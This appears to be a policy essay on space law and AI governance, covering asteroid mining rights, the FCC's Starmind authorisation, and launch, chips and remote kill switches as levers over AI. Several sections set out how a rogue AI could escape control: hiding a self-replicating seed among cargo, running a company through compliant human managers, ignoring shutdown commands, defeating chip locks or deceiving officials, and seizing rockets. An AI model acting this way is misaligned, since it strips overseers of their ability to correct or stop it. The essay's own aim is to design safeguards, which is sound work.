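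Fewer than 20 states belong to the Moon Agreement, and none of them is a major space power. The United States formally rejected the agreement in a 2020 executive order. Australia belongs to the agreement but has also signed the Artemis Accords.

A working group of the UN committee on outer space has been trying to find common ground. It is due to finish a set of recommended principles for space resources in 2027, when its work plan ends. Governments wouldn't have to follow these principles, but the principles could still have some influence, because the meaning of the treaty's vague words depends partly on what states do and say about them. The Space Review predicts that practice will settle the question in favour of extraction once a company has mined something and sold it.

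### Would a company run by an AI qualify?

The US law of 2015 gives rights to American citizens, and it defines citizens to include any company formed under federal or state law. The company doesn't need a human owner or director. An LLC without members, or one of the artificial intelligence companies that Delaware is considering, would therefore seem to qualify, although an AI acting without a company would not.

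The company wouldn't need a launch licence either if it bought a flight from SpaceX, because SpaceX would hold the licence. Officials would learn from the payload review that the company owned the payload, but they might not learn that an AI ran the company unless they asked. The FCC's application for a radio licence does include questions about ownership and control, which a company with no human owner would have trouble answering in the normal way.

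Luxembourg's law would be harder to satisfy because it requires the people who manage a mining company to have a good reputation and relevant experience. But the company could appoint human managers who met this test and then did whatever the AI recommended.

Supervision could become difficult if the company disappeared, for example if Delaware dissolved it for breaking the rules of its trial. The machines on the asteroid might keep working, and the United States would still have jurisdiction over the seed it had registered, but officials would have no company to fine or manager to instruct. They would have to control the machines directly or find someone who could.

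### The Starmind authorisation

On 25 November 2026, the FCC authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million AI satellites, the first US authorisation for data centres in orbit. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) records that SpaceX's application described the constellation, called Starmind, as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use the Sun's full power. The finished constellation would be a very small step towards that, but its authorisation is the clearest example so far of a government deciding whether a company may put AI and solar power into space on a large scale.

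The FCC's Space Bureau made the decision without a vote of the commissioners. According to YAC News' *US approves up to 1 million SpaceX AI data centre satellites* (2026), SpaceX assumes that each satellite weighs three tonnes, and its chips would draw 175 kilowatts on average. A million satellites would then weigh three million tonnes and use 175 gigawatts. If a Starship carries 150 tonnes, launching them all would take 20,000 flights, or nearly four a day until the final deadline, not counting replacements.

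Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026) lists the deadlines:

| Date | Satellites in operation |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 |

The licence lasts 15 years from when SpaceX certifies that the first satellite works. If that happened in 2028, the licence would expire in 2043, only three years after the last deadline. SpaceX can decline the grant until 25 December 2026. The bureau waived the usual bond, so SpaceX would lose less if it missed the deadlines.

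**Radio.** The satellites will mostly communicate by laser, through SpaceX's Starlink network. The FCC allowed them to use two radio bands only for backup and emergency control, as CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* explains. SpaceX must coordinate with other operators and immediately stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference.

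The FCC's authority comes from its control of radio, and US law requires no licence for a laser link, so a seed that communicated only by laser might avoid the FCC. Mondaq notes that orbital data centres raise questions about how far the agency's authority extends beyond radio.

**Debris.** The satellites would fly in six groups of orbits, between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up. The bureau approved SpaceX's debris plan only for the two groups below 600 kilometres, which could hold about 200,000 satellites. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that SpaceX still needs an approved plan for the four higher groups. SpaceX could therefore meet the 2035 deadline under its present plan, but not the 2038 deadline.

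SpaceX had asked to send some of the higher satellites into disposal orbits, including orbits around the Sun, at the end of their missions. The normal rule requires satellites in low orbit to burn up in the atmosphere within five years of finishing their missions. The bureau postponed its decision because SpaceX hadn't provided enough information.

Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application over concerns about interference, congestion, debris and damage to astronomy. The bureau rejected their petitions. The Secure World Foundation, which studies space safety, was also worried about collisions and about how satellites affect the atmosphere when they burn up, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

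SpaceX replied that computing in orbit would spare the land, electricity and cooling water that data centres use on Earth. It promised to keep the satellites too faint to see with the naked eye and to start at low altitudes, where a dead satellite falls out of orbit within two years. It dismissed Amazon's warnings about congestion as "fearmongering".

Critics also wanted an environmental review. Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear (2026), in *Comment*, wrote to the FCC about how the main US environmental law applied to its decision. The FCC required no further assessment, relying on an October 2026 ruling that treats licensed operations in space as happening outside the country, where the law doesn't apply. The FAA still has to assess the environmental effects of the launches.

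YAC News reports that the bureau considered the effects of burning up so many satellites too speculative. It also decided that launch emissions and infrared heat were outside its remit, and it did not examine whether the project made economic sense.

The reported conditions don't deal with the AI on board. They don't restrict which models may run on the satellites, who may rent the computing power or how much of it one customer may use, and they don't require SpaceX to show that people could shut down a misbehaving AI. The FCC may have no authority to impose such conditions, since it regulates communications. But no other agency reviewed the AI either, so the United States approved the largest AI project ever proposed for space without examining what the AI might do.

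Other companies have similar plans. The FCC's chairman mentions proposals for 88,000 orbital data centres from Starcloud and 51,000 from Blue Origin (*Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, 2026). In July, the FCC (2026) adopted a reform that makes operators share data about where objects are in orbit but also removes many older licensing rules.

After a dispute over a satellite designed to reflect sunlight onto Earth, the American Astronomical Society suggested that Congress give the wider questions to the Office of Space Commerce or a new regulator, according to Scientific American's *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers*. That body could also examine the AI if Congress told it to.

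### Is it legal to seize power with a Dyson swarm?

Jordan Stone claims it is completely legal today to take power by building a swarm of collectors around the Sun. He points out that each part has a precedent. NASA's Parker Solar Probe already collects sunlight in orbit around the Sun, and nobody has objected. American law lets companies mine asteroids. Japan and the United States have brought asteroid samples home and treated them as their own.

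The samples are a weak precedent for an industry because they were small, about 5 grams from the Japanese mission and 120 grams from the American one, and were collected for research, which the treaty expressly protects. A better precedent is a few specks of Moon dust that a Soviet probe brought back in 1970. A private owner sold them at auction in New York in 1993 for $442,500, and they sold for $855,000 in 2018. Governments evidently accept that a person can own material from the Moon, at least in tiny amounts.

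States have also let satellites occupy scarce orbits for decades. Positions about 36,000 kilometres above the equator are valuable because a satellite there stays over the same place on Earth. In 1976 eight equatorial countries claimed the orbit above their territory in the Bogotá Declaration, but the space powers rejected the claim. Operators still get positions largely by applying first, under rules that also call for fair access. A company could argue that it may occupy a place near the Sun in the same way.

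The argument becomes much weaker as the swarm grows. One collector leaves the Sun open to everyone, but a swarm that took all the light would exclude every other country, and it would be hard to argue that this wasn't appropriation "by means of use or occupation". The treaty sets no percentage at which lawful use becomes appropriation. Collecting a thousandth of the Sun's light might well be legal, even though that is vastly more than Earth receives.

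Article IX also requires states to show "due regard" for one another's interests in space and to consult before doing anything that might seriously interfere with another state's activities. A government that let one of its companies shade other countries' solar panels in orbit would probably breach Article IX. If the swarm's owner threatened Earth with its lasers, the United Nations Charter's ban on threats of force would also apply, because Article III extends the Charter to space.

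Stone is right that no rule clearly forbids the early stages, but calling the plan "completely legal" goes too far. The Article VI duty to supervise applies from the beginning, the legal basis for mining an entire asteroid is disputed, and the final stages would probably break several rules.

Enforcement is the larger weakness. No international court can rule on a treaty dispute unless the states involved have agreed to its authority. A state can also leave the treaty with a year's notice. At the pace in Stone's example, the swarm would roughly triple during that year. The company's own government could act faster, but it might prefer to share in the profits.

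### Limits that take effect later

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing now on limits to the use of resources beyond Earth. The limits could take effect only when the space economy reaches a set size, or when an intelligence explosion begins, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Until then, companies could launch satellites and mine asteroids under existing rules.

Such a treaty might be easier to agree on than an immediate limit. A government that thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely gives up little by signing. One that takes the possibility seriously doesn't yet know whether its own companies or a rival's would be ahead, so it has reason to want protection in case the rival's are. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign.

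Acting early also saves time. Suppose governments need three years to negotiate and ratify a treaty after they notice the danger. If the industry doubles every year, it will be eight times as large when the treaty takes effect. If it doubles every month, it could be 69 billion times as large, unless it runs out of material or power first. With a treaty already in force, governments would only have to confirm that the condition had been met.

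The members of the Moon Agreement promised to create a system for sharing resources once mining was about to become feasible, but they didn't define that moment or write the rules in advance. To avoid this problem, a treaty of the kind MacAskill and Moorhouse propose would need to include the actual limits, such as the share of the Sun's light that one owner may collect.

Seabed mining shows that a deadline can force governments to discuss a problem but can't make them settle it. Under a 1994 agreement, a country that wants to start mining in international waters can give the International Seabed Authority two years to finish its regulations. The Pacific island state of Nauru did this in 2021, and the authority missed the 2023 deadline because its members still disagreed.

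Choosing the trigger is also difficult. Governments might argue for months about whether an intelligence explosion had begun, and the company that knew most about it would have reason to deny it. A measurement such as the amount of computing power that AI developers use for research would be harder to dispute, but a better method might produce the same progress with fewer chips.

Money is the wrong unit for tracking the growth of space industry, although the size of the space economy seems easier to measure. Most of today's space revenue comes from services on Earth, such as television and navigation, and could rise for reasons unrelated to asteroids. A self-copying industry might use everything it made to build more of itself, so it could reach a million tonnes without any revenue.

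Mass or power would be a better measure. For example, the treaty could take effect when machines in space made more than 1,000 tonnes of equipment in a year from local material. That is the mass of ten seeds, so an industry that grew from one seed and doubled every year would pass that threshold in its fifth year, when it weighed only about 2,000 tonnes. But governments would have to detect the activity. Stone thinks there is about a 20% chance that someone could pass off the start of a swarm as ordinary asteroid mining or build it on the far side of the Sun, though probably not for long.

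## Is launch the best point for human control?

A treaty on space resources would need a means of enforcement. During the launch phase, governments can enforce one easily by stopping an AI from getting what it needs. A lever is a point at which people can make an actor change course by granting, refusing or setting conditions on something it needs. Launch is one lever, and advanced chips, electricity and capital are others.

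SpaceX dominates launch. Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026), which uses the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's catalogue, calculates that SpaceX's Falcon rockets carried 2,330 tonnes to orbit in 2025, or 81% of the world's total. From January to mid-November 2026 they carried 1,683 tonnes, or about 77%. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives a slightly lower 2025 figure of 2,213 tonnes. The prospectus also has figures on the other levers, because SpaceX now buys chips and power and raises capital on a huge scale for its AI business.

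| | Launch | Advanced chips | Electricity | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suppliers** | One company carried 81% of mass to orbit in 2025 | A few designers and a small group of chip factories | Thousands of power companies, plus generators on site | Thousands of investors; SpaceX's 2026 prospectus alone lists 23 banks and brokers |
| **How visible is use?** | Very: 165 Falcon launches in 2025, all from known sites | Factories are easy to see, but chips are small and easy to resell | Large sites are obvious: SpaceX's AI computing drew about 1 gigawatt in March 2026 | Public share sales are visible, private funding often isn't |
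| **Who may lawfully refuse?** | The launch company and the government that licenses it | Makers, sellers and governments with export controls | Power companies, and local and state authorities | Any investor or lender; governments on narrower grounds |
| **How fast does refusal work?** | At once, until liftoff | At once for new chips, but about 91% of installed chips still work a year later | Minutes for a site that relies on the grid | Slowly: SpaceX held $15.9 billion in cash in March 2026 |
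| **Does it restrain an AI that stays on Earth?** | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Capital is the weakest point of control because one investor can easily replace another. *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) reports that SpaceX sold more than 555 million shares at $135 each in June 2026. The sale raised about $75 billion and valued the company at just under $1.8 trillion. An investor who refused to buy $1 billion of the shares would have made little difference. Landing a seed near a lunar pole would cost less than 1% of the money raised.

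A power company can cut off a data centre's electricity within minutes, but a customer that expects this can generate its own. Forethought notes that a grid connection can take up to five years in many parts of the United States. The AI developer xAI avoided the wait by using gas turbines and opened a data centre in Memphis in 122 days.

That leaves launch and chips as the two strongest levers.

### The case for launch

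Nobody can launch a large rocket in secret. It leaves from a known site, and early-warning satellites detect the heat of its engines. It also needs a licence, which American officials are willing to withhold. After Starship's 12th test flight, in May 2026, the FAA required an investigation and grounded the rocket until the agency was satisfied that the problem didn't endanger the public.

The FAA's current approvals also limit Starship to 145 launches a year. Forethought calculates that that many launches would put only about half a gigawatt of computing into orbit annually, so the limit is a serious obstacle to orbital data centres. It would hardly affect a seed, which needs about three flights, so officials would have to examine the cargo to stop one.

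At present, a seed would be hard to overlook. Landing one near a lunar pole requires putting 400 tonnes into low orbit, which is 14% of the mass launched worldwide in 2025. If Starship made 145 full flights a year, 400 tonnes would be less than 2% of its annual cargo. In Forethought's faster scenario, with 10,000 flights a year, it would be about 0.03%. An AI could also divide the parts among several companies' cargoes and assemble them in orbit. Inspection will therefore get harder as launch gets cheaper, which is a reason to set the rules while there are still few flights.

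The strongest reason to act at launch is that a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken approval. The owner of a harmless cargo can apply again, but officials may never regain control of a seed that has left Earth. Suppose an inspection delays a $600 million launch by three months, which costs $15 million at 10% annual interest. If losing control of a seed would do $1 trillion of damage, the inspection is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of that loss by at least one in 67,000.

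The delay could hurt the owner far more in a race. If industry in space doubled every month, an owner who lost three months would have an eighth as much as a rival who started on time. Governments could avoid this by imposing the same inspection on everyone, but every country that can launch a seed would have to agree.

### How orbital computing would move control

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that launch could become the main point of control over AI in general, which worries him.

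Many authorities have some influence over AI today. California can regulate it because companies develop it there. New York and the European Union can shut companies out of valuable markets. A county with a data centre can refuse permits or power, and its residents can protest. Leicht expects several of these sources of influence to weaken. As AI takes over research, governments will gain less influence from having researchers in their territory, and AI companies may come to depend on fewer customers. Data centres would then be the main thing local people could still control.

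If the data centres moved into orbit, local people would lose that too. The FAA, the FCC and the authorities around a few launch sites would make the important decisions. One of those sites is Starbase, a town of about 500 residents where more than 4,000 people work for SpaceX and the mayor is a SpaceX executive. People who oppose a data centre can now lobby their county, but if it were in orbit they might have to persuade the US Senate. Leicht thinks national politicians find it easier to ignore public anger when they can appeal to security or economic growth.

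Governments would also lose the ability to intervene in person. On Earth, police or soldiers can enter a data centre and disconnect it. American courts would still have authority over an American company's satellites in orbit, but officials would have few options if the company or its AI ignored a ruling. Leicht describes the choice as shooting down the country's own satellites or hoping that the company still cares about court orders.

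All this depends on orbital data centres becoming practical, and Leicht admits that they may not. Tokos doubts that companies can cool them, and cites an estimate that one centre would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators. But going by Forethought's figures, radiators of that size could cool about 126 megawatts of computing, and Forethought expects cooling to be a small part of the cost. It considers chip failures and slow links between satellites more serious problems.

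Even if orbital computing succeeds, the move to orbit would take years. In Forethought's slower scenario, about 4 gigawatts of computing capacity reach orbit during 2031, when data centres on Earth might use 100 gigawatts or more. Leicht also accepts that governments could still control AI through the supply of chips, so launch wouldn't be the only point of control. But it follows from his argument that governments can decide only before launch whether the satellites should carry a means of shutting them down.

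### Remote shutdown

Leicht wants governments to require an "ironclad remote oversight and kill switch system" before companies put enough computing into orbit to be dangerous. Members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, but he points out that a legal power to stop an AI is of little use if nobody can reach the machines.

In the simplest system, officials could send a command to switch off the chips, but an AI that controlled the satellite's radio could ignore it. Leicht therefore suggests that a cautious government might want a dead man's switch, which stops the chips unless they keep receiving permission to run.

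To make such a switch, engineers might build a lock into each chip before launch. Every few days, officials would send a message that names the satellite, gives an expiry date and carries a digital signature that only they can produce. The lock would check the signature and let the chip run until that date. If officials stopped sending messages, or the AI cut off communication, the chip would stop when the last message expired.

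If each permission lasts a week, a rogue AI stops within a week, and the satellites can keep working through a few days of radio failure. Shortening the permission to an hour would stop the AI sooner, but a brief fault on the ground could then shut down services that hospitals or banks rely on.

Who controls the signature matters as much as the lock itself. A president who could sign renewals alone could switch off a critic's computers by refusing to sign. If renewal needed signatures from three of five independent bodies, no single body could stop the satellites or keep them running against the wishes of the others. A thief would also have to steal three keys instead of one.

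The lock would suit orbital data centres because nobody can visit them. Forethought counts the lack of repairs as a major drawback, but an AI without robots would also struggle to remove the lock. The AI might still find a flaw in the lock, deceive the officials or copy itself to other computers before the permission expired. Engineers couldn't replace a faulty lock in orbit, so they would need to test it thoroughly on the ground.

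A seed is harder to lock because it consists of machines that make and repair other machines. Its robots might be able to bypass the lock or make new chips without one. Governments could ban seeds from making chips, but they would have to enforce the ban at a distance.

No American agency is known to have imposed a shutdown condition of this kind, even on SpaceX's million satellites. The FAA could perhaps impose one on national security grounds, though a law giving one agency clear responsibility would be safer.

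### Could an AI win without leaving Earth?

Controlling launch would not constrain an AI that doesn't need to launch anything. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who modelled a company outgrowing the rest of the world, suspects that Earth has enough room for growth that the outcome would be decided before anyone builds much in space.

The available energy supports his argument. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, while roughly 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth. Energy use could double almost ten times before it reached a tenth of that sunlight, which would take about a decade if it doubled every year. Land, waste heat and public opposition might stop that growth much sooner, but a company wouldn't need to get that far to dominate everyone else.

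An AI that had already gained dominance on Earth could have any rocket it wanted, so people would have to stop it earlier by restricting its chips or electricity. Controlling launches is therefore useful mainly if growth on Earth is slow, several powers are still competing, or a weaker actor tries to overtake the leaders by going to space first.

### Are chips the better lever?

Forethought expects that once Starship flies often, chip production will limit orbital computing more than launch does. SpaceX's prospectus supports this, warning investors that large-scale orbital AI would need significantly more chips than the company can now get, and that its suppliers depend on a concentrated group of factories. SpaceX has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers and buys from them order by order, so they could refuse the next order without breaking an agreement.

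Unlike launch controls, chip controls also work against an AI on Earth. If the main danger is an AI that needs enormous computing power to improve itself, controlling chips is clearly the better option.

The answer changes if the danger is a seed. Its computers might need only 100 kilowatts, a ten-thousandth of what SpaceX's AI business already uses. The chips would cost a few million dollars, and a buyer could hide them among ordinary purchases, so chip controls would be very unlikely to catch the order. But the seed's 400 tonnes of cargo would still have to pass through a launch site to reach low orbit.

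After the seed lands, control over launch and control over chips begin to overlap, because officials who control launch also control the industry's supply of imported chips. Limiting how many spare processors a seed may carry would make later refusals to launch more chips much more effective.

SpaceX may make chips a weaker point of control by producing its own. It is planning a chip-making project called Terafab with Tesla and Intel. The long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware each year. SpaceX's prospectus warns that the project may fail and that neither Tesla nor Intel has to stay in it. If it succeeds, the company with the most rockets will depend less on other companies' chip factories.

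### Other countries' rockets

If the United States refused a launch, an AI could look for another country that would allow it. At the moment, it would have trouble finding one with enough rockets. SpaceX carried more to orbit in 2025 than China has in its history. Kadoa estimates that everyone else combined carried 537 tonnes that year, so sending a seed to the Moon would take about three-quarters of their annual payload.

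SpaceX's lead over China may not last. Its 165 Falcon launches in 2025 were nearly twice China's total, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets into orbit in 2025* (2026), but China already has a substantial launch industry and a strong reason to expand it. Forethought reports that China's Long March 9 rocket, which could carry 150 tonnes to low orbit, as much as a Starship, should fly between 2030 and 2033. China has also launched 12 satellites for a computing network that has run one of Alibaba's AI models in orbit.

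Other countries could offer launch sites even without their own rockets. Leicht suggests Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia, because rockets there can head north or south over the sea into the orbits that suit solar-powered data centres. He thinks more spaceports would reduce the US government's power over other countries' AI. But they could also help a company escape American rules. An American company needs a US licence even to launch from abroad, so to avoid this it would have to move its ownership as well as its rockets.

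The more countries that can launch a seed, the less protection one country's refusal gives. If each government independently had a 90% chance of refusing a dangerous launch, the chance that all of them would refuse would be 81% with two governments, 59% with five and 35% with ten. Real decisions wouldn't be independent. Governments could agree to refuse, or they could race, each approving a seed because it feared that a rival was about to launch one.

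A launch agreement would therefore need to cover every state with heavy rockets. Only one or two states have them now, so governments have a much better chance of reaching an agreement than they would after the technology had spread.

### When the launch company is also the customer

An AI may not need to get a rocket from an outside supplier, although the launch-phase argument assumes that it does. SpaceX merged with xAI on 2 February 2026, so the company that carries most of the world's cargo to orbit now also develops AI. If Grok or its successors ran part of SpaceX's business, they could recommend a launch without having to negotiate with one.

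SpaceX was already its own largest customer in 2025, when its Starlink satellites made up 84% of the mass it launched. Excluding Starlink, the world sent 909 tonnes to orbit that year, and SpaceX carried only about two-fifths of it. Its dominance therefore comes largely from launching its own satellites, which it can do without any other company's agreement.

Other customers are finding it harder to get a flight. By August, SpaceX had told at least seven satellite makers that Falcon 9 had no free places until 2028 or 2029, according to CFi.CN's *SpaceX火箭优先自用Starlink 卫星公司发射排至2029* (2026). Two of the main American alternatives, Blue Origin's New Glenn and United Launch Alliance's Vulcan, were grounded at the time. SatNews' *Avio Reports Influx of Commercial Satellite Customers* (2026) describes customers turning to Avio, an Italian rocket maker, after SpaceX froze new Falcon 9 orders. In *Every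 Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative* (2026), the consultant Glenn Canales argues that launch now limits satellite networks more than money or radio frequencies do.

Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing* quotes SpaceX as saying it may put its own cargo ahead of additional US government contracts and other customers to achieve its goals for orbital computing. SpaceX might therefore refuse to carry an independent AI's seed for commercial reasons, but that refusal would protect people only from SpaceX's competitors.

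SpaceX also supplies some of those competitors. According to SpaceWar, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use a data centre in Memphis under an agreement that runs until May 2029. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take away much of a rival's computing power. Tokos adds that OneWeb and Amazon Leo, which compete with Starlink, depend on SpaceX for launches.

When a launch company is its own customer, government licensing is the main external check that remains. The company's directors, shareholders and engineers might still object, but they would be opposing their own company's project. A rule that required inspection only of outside customers' cargo would miss the company best placed to launch a seed.

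### What people could still do after launch

Some control survives liftoff, though most of it disappears once the industry can do without Earth:

| Control | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Legal action against the operator | While the operator has people, customers or assets on Earth |
| Ground stations | Until the machines can work without instructions or income from Earth |
| Refusing replacement satellites or parts | Until the independence point |
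| Remote shutdown | Until the machines remove the locks or replace the chips; at the latest, the independence point |
| Force | Beyond the independence point, but with less effect as the industry grows and spreads |

**Legal action.** A court can fine a company, seize its assets or imprison directors who ignore its orders. These penalties could be very effective against SpaceX, which had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025 and needs customers, staff and launch licences. They would be much less effective against an AI that had bought one flight through a small company and no longer needed the company. After the independence point, courts could still imprison the directors, but that wouldn't stop the machines.

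Closing a data centre's ground stations would cut off its customers and reduce its owner's income. Leicht doubts that this would work for long, because the owner could build new stations elsewhere. Jamming has had mixed results. Forethought reports that Iranian jamming in 2026 stopped more than 80% of the data on some Starlink connections, but SpaceX reduced the loss to about 10% in some areas. Cutting communication with a rogue AI could backfire, because without a dead man's switch the AI would keep running and nobody could send it a command.

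Refusing new launches would gradually reduce an orbital data centre's computing power, because its satellites could not be replaced. Besides the 9% of computing power lost each year, Forethought assumes that each satellite lasts only five years. A network with satellites evenly spread in age would have about three-quarters of its computing power one year after launches stopped, just over half after two and a third after three. Replacing a fifth of SpaceX's planned million satellites each year would take about 4,000 Starship flights, 28 times the FAA's present limit.

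That dependence gives a government strong influence over a company that wants to stay in business. That influence would be of little use in an emergency, because a dangerous AI could do a lot in two years. An owner who expected an embargo might also launch spares early or run old satellites beyond their planned life.

Destroying satellites by force is possible but expensive. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars and a replacement satellite a few million. Even at $10 million each, shooting down a million satellites would cost $10 trillion, and the debris could make those orbits unusable for everyone. A nuclear explosion in space could disable many satellites at once, but it would also damage other countries' satellites and violate the Outer Space Treaty. Microwave weapons and spacecraft that approach their targets would create less debris, but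 no country has enough of them to disable a large network.

Leicht nevertheless makes a cautious case for more anti-satellite weapons on Earth. If one country seemed about to produce an uncontrollable superintelligence on orbital computers, other countries might be able to deter it by threatening to destroy the computers. Widespread debris would do the most harm to the country with the most satellites. He accepts that these weapons are imprecise and could escalate a conflict. A government that had them might also attack because it had misread an ordinary research project.

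An asteroid factory would be harder to hit than a satellite. A missile built for low orbit can't reach the asteroid belt, and a spacecraft that can might take a year or more. If the industry doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times as large after a one-year trip. Force is therefore most useful soon after the seed lands, while there is still only one site to attack.

### Dangers of the lever

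A government that can stop a dangerous launch can also stop one it dislikes. It might block a political opponent's satellites or remotely shut down a foreign country's AI services. Leicht points to the US Defense Department, which used its power to label suppliers a "supply chain risk" in a dispute with Anthropic. He worries that control over orbital AI could fall by default to whichever official supervises launches, because nobody planned for that office to matter so much.

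Spreading launch sites among more countries would limit this abuse but make a refusal easier to evade. A better compromise might be for several countries to agree on the same grounds for refusal and let each other's inspectors see the cargo. A company could then still choose where to launch, but it couldn't pick a country for its weaker safety rules.

The regulator could also come to serve the company it regulates. In 2025 SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main US national security programme, and all five of NASA's crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. If the US government grounded SpaceX, it would delay its own satellites and astronauts. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) presents research by Alessio Terzi and Stefano Marcuzzi, who compare SpaceX to the East India Company. They argue that no American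 administration has a strong reason to restrain SpaceX, because doing so would slow the US in its race with China.

Terzi and Marcuzzi recommend writing conditions on competition and access to data into government launch contracts, and keeping alternative rockets available. These measures would make it easier for a government to refuse a launch. Terzi and Marcuzzi also suggest public representatives on company boards and limited public shareholdings. Shares would give officials more information about the company's plans, but the government would then profit from the launches it was supposed to judge.

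Even honest inspectors would refuse some legitimate projects. Suppose one cargo in 1,000 contains a hidden seed, and inspectors detect 99% of seeds but wrongly suspect 1% of harmless cargoes. For every seed they caught, they would stop about ten harmless cargoes, which might include weather satellites, telescopes or equipment for a lunar research station. Published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would reduce the harm from these mistakes.

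Refusing every launch an AI wanted would create a different danger, because the AI would have less to lose by trying to seize a rocket. Governments that want it to keep trading would need to offer it some launches, such as one carrying a mining machine that couldn't copy itself and had a working shutdown lock.
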